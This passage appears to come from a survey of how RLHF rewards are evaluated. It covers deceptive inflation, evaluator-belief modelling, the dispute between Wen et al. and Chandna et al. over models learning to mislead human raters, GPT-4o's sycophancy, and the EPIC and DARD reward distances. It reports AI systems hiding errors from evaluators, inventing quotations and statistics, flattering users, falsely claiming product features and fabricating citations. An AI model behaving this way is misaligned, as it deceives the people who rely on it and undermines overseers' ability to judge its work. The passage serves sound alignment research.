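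Suppose the installation works half the time, and the evaluator considers those two explanations for a silent log equally likely. A hidden failure has a true return of 1 − 6 = −5, and stopping after the drivers has a return of 1. The evaluator therefore values the silent log at −2, the average of the two.

| What the assistant does next | True expected return | Observed expected return | Net error |
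|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

Hiding errors lowers the true return by 0.5 but raises the evaluator's overestimate of that return by 1.5. The behaviour therefore looks 1.0 better to the evaluator, and RLHF selects it, an outcome called deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious evaluator would remove that incentive. With these rewards, hiding errors has no advantage once the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a five-in-six chance of concealing a failure. But suspicion can also make the evaluator undervalue stopping early. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, because trying has an expected return of −2.5. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4.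 RLHF then selects an attempt with normal logging, which usually fails but shows the failure in the log. The policy loses 3.5 points of true return because the evaluator would probably mistake stopping for a hidden failure. In another example, the assistant proves that an installation worked by printing a long log that the user would rather not see.

Lang and colleagues also fitted rewards to a simulated evaluator's choices in the CUDA example, and the resulting policies switched between hiding errors and normal logging exactly where the theory predicted. The environments have only a handful of states, so this confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often large models would behave this way. The theory assumes that, apart from some randomness, the evaluator chooses whatever has the higher return according to their beliefs, which real people often fail to do. An evaluator who knew exactly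 which policy the assistant followed and reasoned perfectly about it would judge it correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues regard that case as unrealistic.

### Working out what the evaluator believed

Standard RLHF goes wrong here partly because it applies the evaluator's verdict to what happened instead of what the evaluator believed happened. If the algorithm accounted for the evaluator's belief that the robot hand had grasped the object, it could treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good and not reward hovering in front of the camera.

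Lang and colleagues ask how much an algorithm could learn if it knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons. It could recover the true return function except for a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best, and a remainder they call the ambiguity, ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The ambiguity contains every change to the returns that some reward function could produce (im **Γ**) and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees (ker **B**). Adding such a change to the true returns would not alter any of the evaluator's choices.

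The CUDA example has this kind of ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two successes. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, true returns of 11 for both fit the feedback, but returns of 1 for success with normal logging and 21 for success with errors switched off fit it equally well. A policy trained on the second pair would have a strong incentive to hide errors, even though the algorithm had modelled the evaluator correctly.

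In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF selected a suboptimal action every time. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best action in three of the tests but still hid errors in the fourth. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory left an ambiguity in that test as well as in the fourth.

Specifying beliefs about complete runs is impractical for anything larger. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works or whether a proof is correct. A list λ gives the actual strength of each feature in a run, and a list ε gives the strengths that the evaluator believes are there. If R is the list of values that the evaluator places on the features, then

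true return = λ · R, and the evaluator's judgment = ε · R.

The feedback provides ε · R for each observation the evaluator judges. The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator sometimes believes are present. The algorithm can then calculate the true return of any run by taking the same weighted sum of the evaluator's judgments. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete.

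One of their examples is a vulnerability in code that the evaluator doesn't detect. A simple version has two features, "works" and "has a security hole", worth 10 and −30. If the evaluator never notices security holes, their beliefs are always (1, 0) for a working program or (0, 0) for a broken one, and their judgments are 10 or 0. These judgments would be the same if a security hole were worth +30, so the algorithm can't learn from the feedback to avoid one.

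Now suppose the evaluator spots the hole in one working program, believes (1, 1) and gives it −20. Subtracting the judgment of a safe working program gives −20 − 10 = −30, the value of the hole. The algorithm can apply this penalty to every program with a hole, including those whose holes the evaluator missed. So evaluators can be wrong about many outputs, as long as they sometimes notice each relevant feature and the algorithm has access to what they believed each time.

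Both requirements are hard to meet. Evaluators must at least occasionally recognise every kind of flaw the policy could produce, but their beliefs never reflect a flaw that nobody can understand. The algorithm also needs the lists λ and ε, so something has to detect the security hole in the program and determine that the evaluator missed it. Lang and Forré acknowledge that there is no explicit list of the features people use. Li and colleagues object that hand-built belief models do not transfer to the open-ended exchanges typical of language-model agents.

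Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Lang and Forré go further and drop the requirement of an exact model. They require only a complete model that can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, which they call covering the true model. A richer set of features can cover the true model if a linear formula translates it into the evaluator's features in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but this proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it.

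### Why the test repeats the mistake

Without a working model of the evaluator's beliefs, developers have to take the evaluator's verdicts as they are. Casper and colleagues point out that when human approval is the signal for both training and evaluation, failures in the two will be correlated. If the reward model has learned to favour persuasive errors because evaluators approved them, the policy will produce more of them, and evaluators in the final test are likely to approve them again.

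Recruiting new evaluators doesn't solve this if they make the same mistakes. Casper and colleagues note that annotators' errors can be correlated, because annotators may share misconceptions and, when paid per example, have the same incentive to cut corners.

Taking a majority vote can make a comparison between models worse, even when evaluators err independently, if each evaluator is more likely than not to approve a persuasive mistake. Suppose five people vote independently on each answer, each approving answers at the rates in the earlier example. A majority will approve 99% of correct answers, 32% of plainly wrong ones and 84% of persuasive wrong ones. The persuasive model then gets 91% approval and the more accurate model 86%, whereas the two tied when one person judged each answer.

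OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure in a deployed system that fits this pattern. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Before the launch, OpenAI compared the updated model with the existing one in a test with a small number of users. That test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and started withdrawing it three days later.

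The case is suggestive but doesn't isolate the cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to produce it, and the company did not report a run with only the rating signal removed. It also had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, so the missing test is part of the explanation. Still, user ratings contributed to the reward, and users' favourable reactions then contributed to the decision to launch.

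### When test evaluators know more

The argument fails if the people who test the policy have more time, knowledge or access than the people whose judgments trained the reward. The measured gain is the change in quality plus the change in the testers' error, which need not rise when the training evaluators' error does. Suppose a specialist approves 90% of correct answers, 5% of plainly wrong ones and 10% of persuasive wrong ones. The persuasive model and the more accurate model had seemed equally improved, but this specialist approves 50% of the persuasive model's answers and 73% of the more accurate model's, compared with 47.5% of the original model's.

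Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, experienced model designers spent significant time with the model, and some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. The company later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to give such impressions more weight, even when the metrics look good.

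When better evaluators are available for testing but aren't used for training, the usual reason is cost. A developer may be able to pay specialists to check a few hundred answers for a test, but not to make the much larger number of comparisons needed to train a reward model. Lang and colleagues mention the compromise of mixing expensive judgments based on everything that happened with cheap ones based on a partial view.

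The testers' advantage has to address the mistake in question. Viewers of the robot hand couldn't judge depth from the flat video, and watching it for longer would not have helped. If the researchers had trained the hand using judgments of the plain video but tested it with the white lines added, the test could have exposed the fake grasps. For question answering, an answer key gives testers a similar advantage, and experimenters have used one to check whether training raises approval without raising correctness. AI assistance may also help, as long as the assistant doesn't share the evaluators' blind spots.

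A test with better-informed evaluators can lose its advantage when a developer uses it to choose which policy to release. If a developer trains twenty policies and releases the one that specialists like best, the winner will tend to give good answers, but also to have errors that the specialists happened to miss, so their approval will overstate its quality. Testing it on new questions removes the part of this overestimate that was due to chance, but not the part due to errors that the same specialists would miss every time.

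## Experiments on whether training raises approval without raising correctness

An experimenter can test whether training has produced better answers or more persuasive mistakes by having people judge answers from before and after training, then checking both the answers and the judgments against a key the judges never saw. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with paid human evaluators and found that approval rose while correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the earlier study's code and found faults in the training setup that may explain much of that result.

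### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is the true reward, R*, which in their experiments depends only on whether the output is correct. The human reward is one person's judgment of the output, made under a time limit. The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward, usually a reward model. They expected that a policy trained to exploit the substitute's weaknesses would exploit similar weaknesses in people.

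The first task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word). Wen and colleagues kept two choices for each question, the correct one and the wrong one that had tempted the most people. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had answered without a time limit. The model had to pick one choice and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

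For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the policy, each with a different reward model. One reward model was task-specific, trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments of this kind. The other was general, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' responses.

The second task had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the training reward was based on a study of how the evaluators checked programs. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 for a program that passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 for any other. This rule agreed with the evaluators (correlation 0.59) almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.63).

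Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had the story to refer to and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each dataset, never told evaluators which model had produced an output, and never showed anyone the same question twice.

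### More approval, more mistakes

The table gives the results before and after training. An evaluator approved an output by reporting more than 50% confidence that it was correct, so "unsure" counted as disapproval. Wen and colleagues computed the last column only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
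|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Approval equals correctness plus evaluators' net error, so nearly all the increase in approval came from error. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

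Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in the programming one, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the overall increase alone. Evaluators also did not try less hard with the trained models. In the reading experiments, they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions. In the programming experiment, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

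Evaluators' explanations of their verdicts suggest how the outputs had changed. Both reading models invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model defended the same answer throughout and invented plausible quotations or statistics. One evaluator, shown an argument with invented figures, wrote that the statistics indicated the answer was right.

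After training, the programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first one. Training had not used the evaluators' tests, but it had rewarded the model for passing similarly simple ones.

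### Training on the answer key

Wen and colleagues also trained both models on R* itself, rewarding the reading model only for correct choices and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Evaluators then judged the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the substitute rewards.

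Training did not reward the reading model for improving its arguments, so they remained unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". When judging programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. A developer comparing the training runs by approval alone would have preferred those that taught the models to be persuasive rather than correct.

Reinforcement learning on a correct reward produced much less misleading behaviour than training on the flawed rewards, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused it. This comparison doesn't establish that an ordinary reward model would be as flawed as the ones in the experiment.

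### The missing stories

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on the experiment, and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues released answered B 88.5% of the time.

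The code suggested an explanation. During training, it cut each story off after a fixed number of tokens, leaving less than a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to determine the answer. In about 86 to 88% of cases it did not. (GPT-4o chose the right answer from the full story more than 90% of the time, so it understood most of the questions.)

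The task-specific reward model received even less information. Its inputs were the question, the two choices and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. It therefore could not check whether a quotation was real or an answer was correct, and could only learn what convincing arguments tended to look like. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper lists these inputs, but the main text does not discuss the story's omission.

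Together, these faults meant the policy could learn little except how to persuade. It usually couldn't work out the answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified a correct one. Chandna and colleagues argue that a company training a real product would treat both as major bugs. They conclude that the experiment belongs with earlier studies that deliberately induced misleading behaviour, although Wen and colleagues had contrasted those studies with their own "standard" setup.

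### A repaired run

Chandna and colleagues then trained with complete stories, which both the policy and the reward model could read. This required a model that could take in longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also told the policy to reason before answering, and their prompts describe a checker that marks which quotations appear word for word in the story.

The reward rose as before, but accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (The training curve in the appendix has different endpoints, 36% and 70%.) With the story available, the policy could gain reward by being right, and mostly did so.

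Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they ran an ablation, which undoes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and hid the story from the reward model. Accuracy dropped to near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain in correctness. But reward hacking, which they defined as the reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return.

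Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but reintroducing that fault alone did not bring the hacking back. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed as well. The researchers did not test these separately, partly because each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors. They argue that the result is fragile either way, since it disappeared after a change of model or a modest improvement in prompting.

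Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking to require a fall in accuracy. The human study by Wen and colleagues would not meet that definition, because approval rose while correctness stayed roughly flat. The ablated model, still close to chance, might likewise have become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Only human evaluators could have shown whether it had, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

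They also did not redo the programming runs or retrain with the task-specific reward model, although they saw no reason why that model would avoid the same problem. They did inspect the code for the programming experiment, which cut off the problem description in 30 to 35% of cases and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read, which may explain part of the effect, but nobody has measured how much.

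The programming result therefore has stronger support than the reading result. Most problem descriptions were complete, and the training reward, though crude, reflected a real property of each program. Training on R* also improved the programming model's correctness. If those runs used the same length limits, the limits did not stop the model from learning to write better programs when the reward favoured them.

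### The original authors' reply

The December 2025 version of the re-examination includes a reply that Wen and colleagues wrote before the criticism was published. They argue that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer they rate, and a reward model without the article simulates that kind of supervision. They add that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software and among companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories. They still regard the deception of human evaluators as unintended, because they never prompted the models to deceive, fine-tuned them on deceptive examples or wrote a reward for deception.

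Chandna and colleagues answer that in the earlier work cited as a precedent, judges without the full story had other help, such as a tool for checking quotations, whereas the reward model had none.

The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the policy. Evaluators could realistically rate a summary without opening the report, and a reward model trained on their ratings would reflect that missing information. But a developer would normally give the report to the model that writes the summary. Even for the reward model, the simulation was more extreme than the human test it was meant to resemble, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes with the story and the reward model did not see it at all.

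Still, the dispute is mainly about what caused the persuasive errors. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, even though they could consult the story. A policy-performance test based on their approval would therefore have shown improvement.

### When the policy knows the truth

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study a chatbot that advises a customer choosing among three products. The chatbot isn't missing information, because it can see a table with the price and eight features of each product, but the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer buys something or leaves, and then rates the service.

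Liang and colleagues also use the table to calculate how well the customer did, a score they call true utility. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $400 and the customer pays $500 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8.

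As training on immediate ratings progressed, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell, eventually below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. It could have answered correctly from the table it was given, but a false claim earned a better rating.

Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which the evaluator saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement, before giving feedback. True utility then rose along with satisfaction. The method also improved how well people did and how satisfied they were in an online study with real participants. The harm therefore came largely from asking for ratings before evaluators had access to the facts.

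The training feedback came from a language model playing the customer, so the experiment doesn't measure how readily human raters reward such claims. It also tests an extreme case, where the evaluator starts out with no independent information about the features. Lying would earn less reward if the customer could look up the specifications.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language rather than purchases. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. In the paper's marketplace tests, the model produced more of all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). This change in style could mislead people, but the counts don't measure whether readers ended up with false beliefs.

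### Fabricated citations in released models

A training run built for an experiment may have flaws that commercial training lacks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) instead examined openly available models at different stages of their developers' own training. A fabricated reference looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up, so rewards based on appearance could encourage models to invent references.

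The study tested the models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The overall fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. This term covers the later stages, including training on examples and preferences, that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Across fifteen models, asking for citations raised fabrication by 41.5 percentage points more in post-trained models than in their counterparts without post-training. A simple preference model given only surface features of citations, and not whether they existed, favoured the post-trained output 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations.

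The models may have learned to satisfy evaluators who count references without checking them, which would explain these results. But Naboulsi preregistered a more specific prediction, that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it failed. Ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results, because a model trained to follow instructions will try to supply references when asked. The study can't separate these explanations, because post-training combines several kinds of training and the study did not vary the reward. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven".

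A language model checked the citations by searching online. When its searches worked badly, it tended to classify real works as fabricated, so some of the fabrication rates are upper bounds. No human evaluators took part, so the experiment did not measure how often people would have accepted the fake references.

### The GPT-4o update as evidence for both sides

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, which made the model sycophantic, provides evidence from a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The user trial before the launch gave reassuring results. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which tested the model on prepared sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good too. The company's safety evaluations mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, rather than flattery of well-meaning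 ones. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time, but the expert testers' doubts were about tone and style.

OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback, and within two days of the release it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version.

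Critics of behavioural testing see OpenAI's sycophantic update as a case where approval was a poor guide in both training and testing. OpenAI first said that the update had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. It also believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

But the same history also supports testing by behaviour. Expert testers noticed something wrong by using the model, and wider use exposed the problem within days. In its account, OpenAI doesn't attribute either discovery to inspecting the reward. Willison (2025), commenting on this account, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and user trial overrule the expert testers. On that reading, OpenAI had useful behavioural evidence and gave it too little weight.

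OpenAI's remedies mostly add behavioural tests. They include an evaluation for sycophancy, an optional trial phase in which users can give feedback before a launch, and a commitment to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking one.

How far this supports relying on wider use to reveal failures depends on the kind of failure. People can recognise excessive flattery from the text alone once they have seen enough examples or know to look for it. Wider use would help reveal an inaccurate summary of a long report only if somebody had a reason to compare the summary with the report, or if acting on the summary led to a visible failure.

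### Agreement on the incentive, disagreement on its size

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider this clear in theory and say it has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which preference data biases the reward and the biased reward then changes the model's behaviour.

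Chandna and colleagues question how strongly the incentive operates in standard RLHF, where the feedback comes from hired annotators instead of the product's users. Annotators can have instructions, training and access to sources, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up may only be reacting to a pleasant answer. The GPT-4o episode therefore doesn't settle the question for annotators. The study by Wen and colleagues doesn't settle it either, and Chandna and colleagues think its effect sizes are probably much too large. The repaired run is weak evidence in the other direction, since it covers one task and one type of reward model and had no human evaluators.

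To settle whether training raises approval without raising correctness, an experiment would need to give the policy and the reward model the information they would have in practice, train on annotators' judgments, and have people judge outputs from before and after training. It would also need to vary how much the annotators could check, because how strongly training rewards persuasion depends on how often annotators accept wrong answers.

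Such an experiment would still need gold labels (answers known to be right by better means than the evaluators have). Wen and colleagues got theirs from untimed readers and complete sets of program tests, Liang and colleagues from a product table, and Naboulsi from searches for the cited works. Chandna and colleagues also needed them, because the reward rose during training in both the original reading experiment and their repaired version, and only the answer key showed that accuracy had improved in one but not the other.

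## Measuring how far a learned reward lies from a reference reward

Researchers can use an answer key to check whether a policy's outputs are correct, but to check the reward function itself, they need a reference reward and a measure of how far the learned reward lies from it. Subtracting one function's reward values from the other's is a poor measure, because two reward functions can assign very different values and still make exactly the same behaviour optimal.

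### Different numbers, same behaviour

Suppose the cup-stacking arm receives a reward of 2 for each step that ends with the cups stacked, 1 if they are on the table and 0 if they are on the floor. Multiplying these rewards by any positive number, such as 100, multiplies every policy's expected return by the same number, so the best policy is still the best.

Potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged. A programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Programmers often do this to give a learner more frequent feedback. For example, let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 when the cups are stacked and 0 otherwise. Stacking cups that are on the table then earns 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 instead of 2. Keeping them stacked earns 2 + 9 − 10 = 1 instead of 2, and knocking them off the stack onto the floor earns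 −10 instead of 0.

Over a long run, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Each step adds γΦ(s′) for the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount (after discounting) for leaving that state. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds whatever the environment's dynamics (the rules for how actions lead from one state to another). They also proved that any other kind of addition changes the best policies for some reward and some dynamics.

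### How EPIC computes a distance

Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if positive scaling and potential shaping can turn one into the other. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), gives equivalent rewards a distance of zero.

The first stage removes the shaping by putting each reward function into a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

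Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, and A is a random action. The first average covers moves that start from s′, the second covers moves that start from s, and the third covers all moves. If shaping lowers the reward for every move out of s by 10, it also lowers the second average by 10, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The first average cancels the part of the shaping that depends on s′, and the third removes any constant.

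The shaped cup rewards average 4 for moves from the table, −6 for moves from the stack and 0.67 for all moves together. The canonical reward for moving the cups from the table to the stack is therefore 11 + 0.9 × (−6) − 4 − 0.9 × 0.67 = 1. The unshaped rewards give the same result.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table to stack | 2 | 11 | 1 |
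| Stack to stack | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stack to floor | 0 | −10 | −1 |

The second stage removes the scale. The researcher chooses a coverage distribution, which says which moves to compare and how much weight each one gets, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over those moves. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 if the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

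Gleave and colleagues found that correlating the returns of whole runs, which is simpler than using the canonical form, fails when runs start in different states, because shaping then changes their returns by different amounts. In a task where a point moves along a line, correlating returns gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001.

EPIC can also separate rewards that a policy-performance test would not tell apart. In one small grid, two reward functions lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, only one favours a detour away from a cliff. EPIC puts them 0.27 apart even if nobody thinks to test on a slippery grid.

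### The regret bound and its coverage condition

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If R is the reference reward, and a policy is optimal for the learned reward, then

regret under R ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the reference rewards. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the moves made by the best policy for the reference reward and the best policy for the learned one. At every step, neither policy may make any move more than K times as often as the coverage distribution includes it. If one of these policies ends up making only one move, and that move has 1% of the coverage, K is at least 100. If the coverage leaves that move out, no K is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

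The canonical form doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics. Unlike a policy-performance test, the bound therefore also applies to untested environments, as long as the coverage includes the moves the two policies would make there.

The bound can be very loose. With three cup positions, three actions and uniform coverage, K is 27 and ‖R‖₂ is about 1.3 (as a root mean square). At a distance of 0.5 the bound is roughly 2,800, although no policy can earn more than 20. The bound rules nothing out unless the distance is below about 0.004. The theorem shows that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but experiments are needed to find out how well moderate distances predict regret.

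Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where a point has to get around a wall. A reward learned from simulated comparisons was 0.069 from the true reward, and a policy trained on it earned −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and new policies trained on them earned −27 and −31. The gap between the good and bad rewards stayed about as wide when the wall was moved. The policies trained alongside the two bad rewards had done well in the original maze, so someone judging the rewards by those policies would have missed the problem, as in the experiments by McKinney and colleagues.

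The researchers also designed a reward, Mirage, to make the distance misleading. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal. With coverage from random movement, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than the reward learned from comparisons. With coverage from an expert's runs, the distance was 0.00005. But a policy trained on Mirage earned −30. Coverage from a mix of random and expert movement included the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.40.

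Mirage shows why the coverage condition is hard to meet. The comparison needs to cover the moves of a policy trained on the learned reward, but finding those moves may require the policy training that EPIC is supposed to avoid. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible moves. That is feasible in a maze but harder for a language model, whose plausible outputs include any text that training might lead it to write.

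### Two references for the cups

The arm that preferred the floor to the table passed its policy-performance test because it could always reach the stack. Its learned rewards might be 2 for the stack, 0 for the table and 1 for the floor, compared with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the reward depends only on where the cups end up and coverage is uniform, the canonical form just subtracts the average, which is 1 in both cases. That leaves (1, 0, −1) for the true reward and (1, −1, 0) for the learned one. Their correlation is

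ρ = (1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + (−1) × 0) / (√2 × √2) = 0.5,

and the distance is √((1 − 0.5) / 2) = 0.5. EPIC finds the error even though the arm's behaviour is perfect.

Now suppose nobody has the true reward, so an evaluator supplies the reference. The evaluator also ranks the floor above the table, so the reference values are 2, 0 and 1, the same as the learned ones. The correlation is therefore 1 and the distance is 0. The regret bound guarantees zero regret, but only under the evaluator's mistaken reward. If stacking becomes impossible, the arm will still sweep the cups onto the floor.

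EPIC therefore needs the true reward, or something known to be close to it. Gleave and colleagues accept that this is rarely available outside benchmarks. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise recommends distance measures for datasets that contain true rewards. A developer who could write down the true reward would usually have no reason to learn one.

Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial solution for cases where the true reward is expensive to consult but not out of reach. A benchmark designer can consult it a limited number of times, fit a proxy, and compare all later rewards with the proxy. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so

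D(learned, true) ≤ D(learned, proxy) + D(proxy, true).

If specialists can judge a summary of a 300-page report in two days, a developer could pay for enough of their judgments to build a proxy and estimate the last term. For outputs that nobody can judge, that term is unknown. With the mistaken evaluator as the proxy, the two terms for the cups are 0 and 0.5, and the developer can measure only the first.

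A benchmark's built-in reward may not capture what people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined a benchmark's rewards for walking and crawling in simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two raters, both researchers on the study, found the movement of all 9 unnatural. Hand-written policies earned similar amounts by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Even without the raters' judgment, hopping backwards is plainly not what a designer means by walking. A learned reward with zero distance from this reference would have the same flaw.

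### Impossible moves and worst-case regret

Later measures fix other problems with EPIC. One is that EPIC computes the averages in its canonical form by drawing the start and end of each move independently, so the averages include rewards for moves that can't happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has had no training on such moves and can give them almost any value.

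Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found that these arbitrary values can make EPIC misleading. In a task with a simulated robot arm, they learned one reward function from labelled rewards and another from simulated comparisons. Policies trained on the first function earned 82, while those trained on the second earned 33. But when the coverage distribution came from random actions, EPIC put the second function slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the first.

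Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to decide where each move could lead. The canonical form becomes

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state the model predicts after s, and S″ is one it predicts after s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they are much closer to possible moves than EPIC's random pairs. In the robot-arm task, DARD put the two rewards in the right order, at 0.050 and 0.064.

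DARD protects less well than EPIC against changed conditions because it assumes the environment will work in much the same way after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unsuitable where all nearby moves earn almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward can be larger than the real differences.

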